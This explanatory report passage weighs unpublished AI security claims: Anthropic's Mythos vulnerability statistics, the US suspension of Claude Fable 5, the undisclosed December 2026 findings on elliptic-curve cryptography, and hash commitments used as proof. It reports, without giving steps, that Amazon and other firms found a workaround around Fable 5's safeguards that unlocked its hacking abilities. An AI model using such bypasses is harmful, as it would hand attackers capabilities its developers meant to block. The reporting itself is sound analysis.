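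Anthropic withheld the details of the more than 99% of flaws that software maintainers had not yet fixed. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify, and they published hashes that would let outsiders check some of the withheld documents later. Anthropic promised to publish those documents no later than 135 days after it reported each flaw to the maintainers. The danger of publishing such details largely ends once a flaw is fixed, whereas the NSA's reasons for secrecy seldom expired.

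In May, Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the results of scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Flaws in open-source software, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Rated high or critical, then checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, according to those checks | 1,587 |
| Real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
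| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported and fixed | 75 |

Six outside security firms did nearly all the checking. They found that about 91% of the flaws were real but only 62% were of high or critical severity. In April, contractors had given the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. The 62% and 89% figures measure different things, but a reader who relied on the April sample would probably have expected more of the flaws to be serious. By the time of the later check, only 65 flaws had a public advisory, about 1% of the number the model had rated high or critical. The public therefore still could not see most of the evidence, though many more people outside Anthropic had now examined parts of it.

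### Epoch AI's review

Some critics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, yet its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which examines the dispute using public evidence, treats writing exploits and finding flaws as separate abilities.

Epoch measured the first by combining about 15 sets of tests into a single index and comparing each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Epoch explained that the models had looked equal because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and because some tests were too easy for both models to show a difference.

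Some of this evidence was not independent of Anthropic. Much of the model's lead came from four sets of tests: one created by Anthropic, two developed with its support, and one belonging to Britain's AISI. Anthropic's involvement does not mean the tests were rigged, but it is a reason to give extra weight to AISI's finding, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, that the model was a step up.

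Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. It counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded, and the total exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But Anthropic's free credits had paid for far more searching, and a company that spends ten times as much and finds 3.6 times as many flaws may simply have searched more. A start-up called AISLE said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented. *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, describes such comparisons as using a simplified setup. Recognising a flaw in a selected passage is easier than finding it in a whole program.

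Curl, a program for transferring data, may have been the hardest test because its maintainers had already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools.

Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch concluded that the claims were not just hype. It judged the model a large advance in writing exploits, but found its practical advantage in finding flaws unclear. The evidence is strongest for exploit writing, the ability that concerned Anthropic most.

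### Whether the warning was marketing

Marcus wrote that he felt the public had been "played" to some degree. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he accused the people behind the warning of following the same routine for seven years: scare, hype, release. He noted that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had helped write OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 before they helped found Anthropic. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram cites the columnist Matt Levine, who calls alarming talk about AI "business negging", after the practice of insulting people to attract them.

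The shared history is weak evidence of bad faith. People who sincerely feared a language model in 2019 would probably warn again about a far stronger one, but so would people who had learned that warnings bring publicity. The journalist Reed Albergotti, who has long experience of weighing corporate claims, judged that Amodei and Clark were not faking their concern (Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*), although a sincere warning can still be good advertising.

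A better test is how much revenue Anthropic gave up by not releasing the model generally. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made a video about the model, argued that a general release could have raised the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Wiblin gave no source for this figure. It suggested that the model might not have been ready, and that Anthropic had reason to build excitement before selling shares to the public. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put the chance that the claims were overstated at 50%.

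Later evidence suggests that Anthropic made a real but limited financial sacrifice. It released a similar model to the public only nine weeks after the April announcement. In the meantime, it planned to charge Glasswing participants two and a half times the later public price once their free credits ran out. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. When it released the public model in June, it planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough capacity. If capacity was equally short in April, a general release would have brought in less money than Wiblin supposed.

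OpenAI's conduct is hard to reconcile with Sam Altman's dismissal of Anthropic's warnings as marketing. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing to give a similar model to a small group of companies. OpenAI may have shared the concern, or it may have wanted some of the same attention.

Developers also have a reason to understate danger, because a developer that finds one may have to delay a launch or add safeguards that annoy customers. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on its cyber safeguards before the June release and began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, which it said had real downsides with those customers. To avoid such measures, a developer could choose easier tests, stop testing early or interpret unclear results in its own favor, and outsiders would not hear about it. Outsiders therefore have reason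 to discount a developer's reassurances as well as its warnings, particularly when a rival is about to launch a competing model.

### The government's secret case against Fable 5

Anthropic released the public model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, but with classifiers that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic said that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. AISI had made some progress towards one.

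The release was consistent with the April warning, because Anthropic had said it would offer such models widely once it had better safeguards. But the company was now asking the public to believe that the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders could try to break them but could not know what better-equipped attackers might achieve.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, and the developer itself now faced a secret claim. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had told officials that its researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said that officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. The formal order came by letter that evening. Anthropic's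 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not specify the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The administration saw a more serious threat. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access.

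Anthropic later reviewed Amazon's report with the government. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the technique led Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, also thought the government's response was out of proportion to the report. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the report down, and it was Anthropic that had shown Moussouris the report.

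The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. This doesn't show who was right, because officials might have lifted the order either because Anthropic had fixed a serious problem or because they had realised that the problem was minor. Anthropic had accepted from the start that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. Its complaint was similar to that of the exporters in the 1990s.

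### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape a rule meant to restrain them for their own benefit. David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing it through "fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In March 2026 he allowed that the company's motives might be ideological. He still called its efforts a form of capture, arguing that requiring permission for new models would help big companies and keep out new companies, according to MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks calls out Anthropic's regulatory plot* (2026).

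In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed rules for the most advanced developers, including outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, singled out a legal "speed limit" on using AI to build its successors, and noted that Anthropic already applied a 14-day version to itself. Axios reported in December that Sacks had again called the plan regulatory capture.

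Amodei had answered the general charge in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes his reply that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. In a copy of his post kept by The Code, he added that fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

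People can test much of this dispute against the text of a rule, without seeing secret evidence. If a law required every developer to spend $10 million a year on outside tests, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but all the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. If the rule exempts small developers, most of Sacks's objection no longer applies.

A rule that binds only the leading companies could still help whichever is ahead. Karpf (2026) made a related point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September, when Amodei published the first part of his essay. Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival and the law made both wait 75 days before using a new model to build the next, Anthropic would probably keep its lead. If only the company with the strongest model had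 to wait, the rival could close up to 75 days of that gap.

Anthropic's findings could be correct even if it would profit from the rules. The accusation of regulatory capture is a reason to discount what the company says about its private tests, but it is much less reason to doubt what AISI or curl's maintainers found themselves.

### Effects on laws and votes

Unpublished findings have influenced the executive branch more clearly than Congress. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security whose measures included a clearinghouse for software flaws. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government on this approach for about ten weeks up to the end of June, so that work would have begun about two weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The timing suggests that the model influenced the order, though officials had other reasons to act.

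The controls on Fable 5 are the clearest case, because they followed directly from Amazon's unpublished report. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described them as an unprecedented use of export control law. According to S&P Global (2026), the Commerce official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

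Members of Congress mostly asked to see the evidence. Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 18 June. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), contains 12 questions, including what the factual basis for the order was and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. They offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. In CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said he would withhold judgement until officials had briefed him. Senator Angus King, an independent, was sceptical partly because the administration was already hostile to Anthropic.

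No legislator appears to have said that an unpublished company finding changed a vote. Sacks blamed Anthropic in 2025 for a "state regulatory frenzy", but he was criticizing the company's political campaigning, six months before it announced Mythos Preview.

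## The undisclosed cryptography findings of 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US government urged organisations to replace their encryption faster than they had planned, because AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the methods in use. Officials did not name the methods. Over the next four days two of the companies confirmed the findings without describing them, and journalists reported that the NSA had already asked AI developers to pause this kind of research.

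Most secure internet connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. Each method relies on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly on an ordinary computer. For RSA, the problem is factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and needs shorter keys, so many browsers and messaging apps use it. A large quantum computer could break both, though nobody has built one big enough. In 2024 NIST released its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature methods designed to resist such a machine. An executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. The secret findings were a reason to speed up a change that was already under way.

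### Private disclosures and reported pauses

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses. They had consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when.

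Nearly everything else about the months before December comes from unnamed sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to unlock encryption. According to VandeHei, who did not name his sources, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also reported that the news alarmed the NSA, that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal it.

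Reuters gave more detail the same day in a story that Geo News also ran, under the title *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The story's main claims came from two people who spoke on condition of anonymity.

| Reported event | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses and told the government | "Recent months" | The companies' joint statement |
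| Three companies told officials about their fast progress | From the summer | VandeHei, who named no source |
| Anthropic paused its cryptography research | October | One unnamed source |
| Google almost stopped its own | November | Two unnamed sources |
| OpenAI paused work on possible breakthroughs | By 30 November | Press reports and two unnamed sources |
| The NSA showed AI companies proposed limits on such research | By 6 December | Two unnamed sources |

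Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, but VandeHei thought it unclear whether all of them had. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters. The Information and the *New York Times* had reported some of the pauses a few days earlier, but all these outlets may have spoken to the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be. Anthropic published cryptography research on 30 November, during its reported pause. It may have finished that work before October, or the pause may have covered only some kinds of research.

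### The lattice papers

Outsiders could examine the research that Anthropic published on 30 November. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), it consisted of four papers with machine-checked proofs. One described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and certain questions about distances within it are very hard to answer. Two of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, depend on that difficulty. Both use structured lattices, whose extra regularity keeps the keys short.

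The attack would let a quantum computer solve some structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. As keys get longer, the attacker's work would eventually grow much more slowly than with an exponential attack, but the new attack may not help against keys of ordinary size. For illustration, if an old attack on a system of size n takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2 to the power of (log₂ n)³, the new attack is far faster at size 4,096 (2^1,728 steps instead of 2^4,096) but far slower at size 128 (2^343 steps instead of 2^128).

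Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that before publishing, Anthropic shared its results with the government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of independent cryptographers. According to Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, the panel found that the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel also said it expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods. Steve Bellovin, in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), joked that the attack had little practical relevance to anyone without a quantum computer larger than the universe. Anthropic had said that the results had no practical consequences for today's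 systems, though they lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

Specialists could therefore correct, within a day or two, the rumours that AI had broken encryption. Readers who distrusted the panel could check the proofs. Anthropic could safely publish this attack because nobody has a machine that could run it, whereas the secret findings concern encryption that people use now. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it meant that outsiders could not check the findings they were asked to act on, only the published attack, which required almost no action from them.

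### The warnings of 2 to 5 December

In a press release on 2 December, the NSA told the people who own, run or supply national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It wrote that the recent discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA issued a statement for a wider audience with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography.

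Both descriptions can be true. The agencies did not say what they meant by a threat that is not "immediate and widespread." It might be some years away, or only a few attackers might have the resources to carry out an attack today. In the second case, a foreign spy agency might already be able to read some messages, which would matter a great deal to the Defense Department but very little to a small retailer.

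Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's call that night. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a cryptography researcher who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". But officials had not made clear whether they meant the lattice papers from two days earlier or something else, and Matishak and Martin could not tell which.

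*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that British officials confirmed on 3 December an undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use, and said it posed no immediate threat. Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. Until then, readers could easily have mistaken a harmless published result for the reason behind the warning.

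NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards that the warning had put in doubt, published its own statement late on 3 December (NIST, 2026). In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) explains that NIST had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in the post-quantum standards. NIST told organisations to switch faster and promised an earlier timetable for retiring older methods, but it named no affected algorithm. Soghoian thought the expression of confidence referred to the published lattice work and did not address the private disclosures. He also noticed that NIST had not linked the statement from its home page or news pages.

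### What the NSA's list gave away

The NSA published technical guidance with its press release, and specialists searched it for the missing names. The NSA told operators to record which algorithms their systems used and to look particularly for any it had not approved. Its examples of unapproved algorithms included, for the most common uses, all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521. The number in these names is the approximate size, in bits, of the numbers the curve works with, and larger curves are harder to break. P-256, a 256-bit curve used across much of the internet, was therefore unapproved, as was a signature method based on Curve25519, another popular curve of about the same size. RSA was not among the examples, and the NSA accepted it as a temporary measure.

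Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, published an interpretation the same day in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). He wrote mainly for other engineers.

| Method | NSA guidance | Valsorda's inference |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 and Curve25519 | Look for these and record them | Probably broken or much weaker than people thought |
| P-384 | Use if post-quantum methods are not yet available | Possibly safe for now |
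| RSA with 3,072-bit keys | Use if post-quantum methods are not yet available | Possibly safe for now |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Switch to post-quantum methods quickly | No new concern |

He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A quantum attack would also need a big advance in quantum hardware to be a significant threat, and the government had mentioned none.

A single discovery could plausibly break a 256-bit curve but not a 384-bit one. The best publicly known attack takes about 2^128 steps against the smaller curve and 2^192 against the larger. If a new method halved both exponents, breaking the smaller curve would take 2^64 steps, which a rich attacker could manage. Breaking the larger would take 2^96 steps, about 4.3 billion times as many.

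The list is weaker evidence against 256-bit curves than it first appears. The NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms in 2015, so it would probably have left the curve out of the guidance even if the companies had found nothing wrong with it. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken or weakened.

The guidance is better evidence about what remains safe. The NSA wrote it for people protecting US secrets, so it would probably not have recommended 3,072-bit RSA, even briefly, if it had known of a practical attack. Officials had said that the discoveries affected something in current use. If RSA, P-384 and the lattice standards are excluded, 256-bit curves are the most likely to be affected.

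Other fragments of evidence suggest the same conclusion. According to Soghoian, Bruce Schneier added to one of his posts that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier did not name the source, and he warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They often apply the word to a system if an attack needs less work than the designers promised, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. Wang (2026) noted in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that Google's Chrome browser was dropping certificates based on P-256 but still accepting the larger P-384.

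Valsorda reached his conclusion in less than a day, and a foreign intelligence agency could have done the same. The warning therefore created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because attackers could infer from it where a weakness might be and learn that AI could find it. The NSA could have hidden more by telling everyone to distrust RSA and P-384 too, but operators who could not yet install post-quantum methods would then have had nothing to use.

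### Confusion over what to do

Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gave that broader advice, telling people to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He wrote on X that his company had been briefed, that the matter was urgent and that he could not yet give all the details. Readers could not tell whether Prince had learned something about RSA that was missing from the guidance or was just being cautious. Shostack (2026) reports in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince later backed off and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack thought were "not very clear".

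Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the announcements. According to Soghoian, Joyce considered the switch a strategic priority, not an emergency. The experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

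Investors reacted before the experts agreed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that bitcoin, which uses a 256-bit elliptic curve for its signatures, fell to a two-year low. Tsai quotes a CoinDesk report that four bitcoin wallets, inactive since the network's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses within hours of the warning. The owners may have been right to move them, but they could not know how much danger they were in.

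The warning matters more to people whose secrets must last longer, because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them when a practical attack becomes available. Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to protect for 75 years or more, whereas he doesn't mind if somebody eventually reads his Amazon purchase history. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) advised ordinary users to keep their software up to date. A hospital faced a harder decision, because its patient records may stay sensitive for decades, its old equipment is difficult to upgrade, and nobody had told it whether a practical attack was one year away or 20.

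### How far to believe the claim

The best reason to believe the weaknesses exist is that two competitors say they found them separately. If one company had exaggerated, the other would have had a commercial reason to say so, as Sam Altman had done over Mythos Preview in April. But the companies wrote their statement together after consulting the government, so their accounts are not fully independent.

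In the earlier example, officials' claim of secret proof raised a listener's belief from 30% to 44%. Suppose each company would support a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. Support from both companies then raises belief to about 87% if they judge the evidence independently, but only to about 70% if the second merely repeats the first.

The companies also promised to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving sooner. They had previously planned to finish several years from now. Bringing the date forward is a costly signal that they take the weaknesses seriously, though a modest one, since they would have had to pay for most of the work eventually. Outsiders will be able to see some of the results, because a computer connecting to a server can detect which encryption the server offers.

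The NSA's interest in codebreaking is usually a reason to distrust its advice on encryption, especially after Dual_EC_DRBG, but its warning about 256-bit curves mostly goes against that interest. If the curves are weak, the agency loses a possible source of intelligence each time someone stops using them. This makes the warning more credible, just as the FBI's lower count of locked phones was more credible because it went against the FBI's interest.

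Wang speculates that the NSA had known about a weakness in elliptic curves since at least 2015 and used it until AI companies rediscovered it. By then, he argues, foreign models would soon find it too, so disclosing it had become safer than keeping it secret. In 2015 the agency stopped approving P-256 and restored RSA to its list of approved algorithms, although it had been urging people to move from RSA to elliptic curves since 2005. The NSA said at the time that it was preparing for quantum computers. Wang finds this unconvincing, because no quantum computer then came close to threatening either method.

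Wang's theory would explain some of the NSA's odd decisions, but there are more ordinary explanations. In 2015 the NSA said it had changed course because firms that had not yet adopted elliptic curves would waste money by doing so shortly before another big switch. Wang and Valsorda also disagree about a later decision. The NSA had long opposed hybrid schemes, which combine an elliptic curve with a lattice method, but it accepted one in its December guidance. Wang suggests that it had opposed them because it knew the curve added little protection. Valsorda thinks its new flexibility supports the reason it had always given, that a single method is simpler.

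Soghoian, who also has no access to the classified evidence, said that whether the NSA already knew is "the question underneath all of this". If it did, the country could have started a slower and cheaper migration years ago. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws it discovers. Soghoian believes the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover mathematical attacks.

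Another suspicion, that the NSA had planted a weakness in the elliptic curves it generated for NIST, had faded only weeks earlier. In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Cook (2026) considered the curves cleared after work by Anthropic researchers in October 2026. The December findings do not revive the accusation. Anthropic and OpenAI described a flaw in the mathematics, and if Valsorda is right, it also affects Curve25519, which the NSA did not design. Its designer was Daniel Bernstein, the mathematician who had fought the export controls in court.

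If officials exaggerated a cryptographic discovery, academics would normally say so within days, as they did with the rumours about lattices. But Soghoian understands that the people who know about the secret findings have sworn not to discuss them, and would lose access to further information if they did. If so, outsiders can infer very little from the lack of public contradiction. He remarked that the NSA, which many cryptographers regard as a malicious actor, had become the most useful source of technical information.

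Secrecy about one finding also makes another less reassuring. Valsorda thought the published lattice attack should increase confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, since the companies had evidently studied both and this was the best attack they had found. That follows only if they would have published a better one. Wang considered whether the government might have suppressed a better attack and thought it would be foolish to try, because a Chinese model could find the same result within a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that their secret findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, but outsiders cannot verify this.

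AI models have probably found a real weakness in a widely used kind of encryption, most likely 256-bit elliptic curves. Its severity is much less certain. Nobody has published an estimate of what an attack would cost, and VandeHei's report that the companies could "plausibly" break encryption with enough computing power is consistent with a cost anywhere from a few million dollars to more than any government could spend.

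### Advice to upgrade and limits on research

An organisation can sensibly follow the upgrade advice without settling these questions. Suppose a firm must switch to post-quantum methods by 2030 anyway, and switching sooner would cost an extra $1 million. If the weakness is real, waiting would cost the firm an expected $20 million in stolen data. Hurrying is worthwhile if the firm thinks the warning has more than a 5% chance of being right. In the earlier examples, even a listener who gave officials' claims no weight put the chance of a threat at 30%.

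A firm that fears the NSA is steering it towards a weak replacement can protect itself with a hybrid scheme, without having to know whether the NSA is honest. An attacker must break both the elliptic curve and the lattice method to recover the key, so adding the lattice method does not make the connection easier to read.

Following the advice is less burdensome than meeting most demands based on secret evidence, but it is still risky. Soghoian fears that hasty changes, made without the years of planning and testing that went into preparing for the year 2000, will bring down important systems. National security contractors risked less by complying, because the NSA's new requirements were due to take effect on 1 January anyway, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

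The reported limits on research would require far more trust. Reuters' two sources said that the NSA was considering whether to require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. It might also demand to see significant code-breaking results first, and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had already publicly confirmed that they were adding safeguards against such use. Reuters could not establish whether the other proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Reuters wrote that a clearance requirement would be the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

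The case for such limits is serious because a company cannot recall a method for breaking common encryption once it leaks. VandeHei notes that the AI companies largely police their own security. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such sensitive work and "who sees what when". However, the government can restrict his company, as it had restricted Anthropic in June.

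The case for the pause depends largely on whether foreign developers would make the same discoveries anyway. Soghoian told Reuters that they would, and that nobody can keep a monopoly on mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement similarly cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right and apply to cryptography, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead. A developer 90 days behind in early December would reach the same point in early March, possibly before Anthropic and OpenAI had finished replacing their own encryption. A pause might still reduce what thieves could steal in the meantime, but it would also stop researchers from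 finding out whether RSA or P-384 has a similar weakness.

The NSA's two jobs also conflict over research limits in a way they do not over upgrades. An agency that sees each new attack first could warn the public, or it could quietly use the attack for a while, and outsiders could not tell which it had chosen. A clearance requirement would make that worse, because the experts best able to challenge the agency would have to promise to keep its secrets. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

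VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, which he compared to "a secret regulatory regime". He said the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, but he named none of them and cited no source, so readers cannot tell whether he meant only publicly known cases, such as Fable 5, or others as well. He approved of the arrangement, calling it "smart, proactive thinking".

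If the report is accurate, the review was closer to what Pozen calls a deep secret than the encryption export controls were. Exporters at least knew about those controls and could challenge them. A company whose model the NSA has quietly delayed may have reasons not to complain in public, and its customers would not know about the delay.

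## Ways to prove part of a claim without releasing the rest

Anthropic and OpenAI could support their December warning about encryption without explaining how an attack works. They could publish a hash commitment, a short code computed from a document they keep secret, and release the document once people had replaced the weak encryption. Anyone could then check the document against the code to confirm that the companies had not changed it.

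### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a code of fixed length. Changing one letter of the document gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code. A researcher who had found a weakness in a cipher could use a hash function like this:

1. Write down the finding, for example "P-256 can be broken in 2^64 steps", with the method.
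2. Add a long random string to the document.
3. Run the document and the string through the hash function, and publish the code somewhere that fixes the date.
4. Later, publish the document and the string, so that anyone can run them through the same function and compare the codes.

Adding a random string to the document before hashing it keeps others from guessing its contents. If the document were only a sentence naming a broken cipher, a stranger could hash the same sentence with each of a few hundred cipher names and see which result matched the published hash. If the researcher added a random 128-bit string, the stranger would have to try up to 2^128 strings for each name.

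A matching hash proves that the document existed by the hash's date and hasn't been altered since, but not that the document is true or important. When Anthropic published hashes in April 2026, it acknowledged that the files behind them could be empty. A hash also can't show that its owner didn't know something earlier. If the NSA published a hash of the elliptic-curve weakness today, Soghoian still wouldn't know whether the agency had found the weakness years ago.

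People can also abuse hashes by publishing many and revealing only the ones that suit them. A fraud could write down all 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses, publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the correct prediction. Outsiders therefore need to know how many hashes someone has published and what happened to the ones they didn't reveal.

### Anthropic's hashes

Anthropic's April post on Claude Mythos Preview included 15 hashes of reports and attack programs for flaws that were mostly still unpatched. They covered, among other things, two web browser exploits, a way past a phone's lock screen and three flaws in cryptography libraries. In mid-July the post still showed only hashes for all 15, even though one of the cryptography flaws had become public the day the post appeared. This did not necessarily break Anthropic's promise, because its 135-day limit for a flaw reported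 on 7 April ended on 20 August.

Anthropic started a much larger public ledger of hashes on 22 May. The ledger held 7,349 hashes by 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026). The company had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629 of them. Anthropic reveals the affected project and the type of flaw once the disclosure period ends. By November the accompanying lists described about 95 flaws with public entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard register of software vulnerabilities. One was a critical flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic.

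Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check a revealed document against its hash. The document names the project, describes the flaw, gives steps to reproduce it and includes a hash of the attack program. The list of contents does not mention a random string, which would make the document harder to guess, but the documents are probably long and specific enough without one.

The dates are less reliable. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and that date can be earlier than when the company calculated or first published the hash. Outsiders can be sure only that a hash existed by the time someone outside the company first saw or saved it. Anthropic could fix this by sending each new hash to an independent public log on the day it is made.

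The ledger partly prevents selective revealing, because Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the hash stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn, but outsiders don't learn what the finding was. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck, counted 245 withdrawn findings among the 2,736 on the ledger about five months after the project began, more than the 202 listed as fixed. Garrity took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91% of the findings its reviewers checked were real. But many of the withdrawn findings may have been real, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry if the flaw was already known or if an edit to the details changes the hash.

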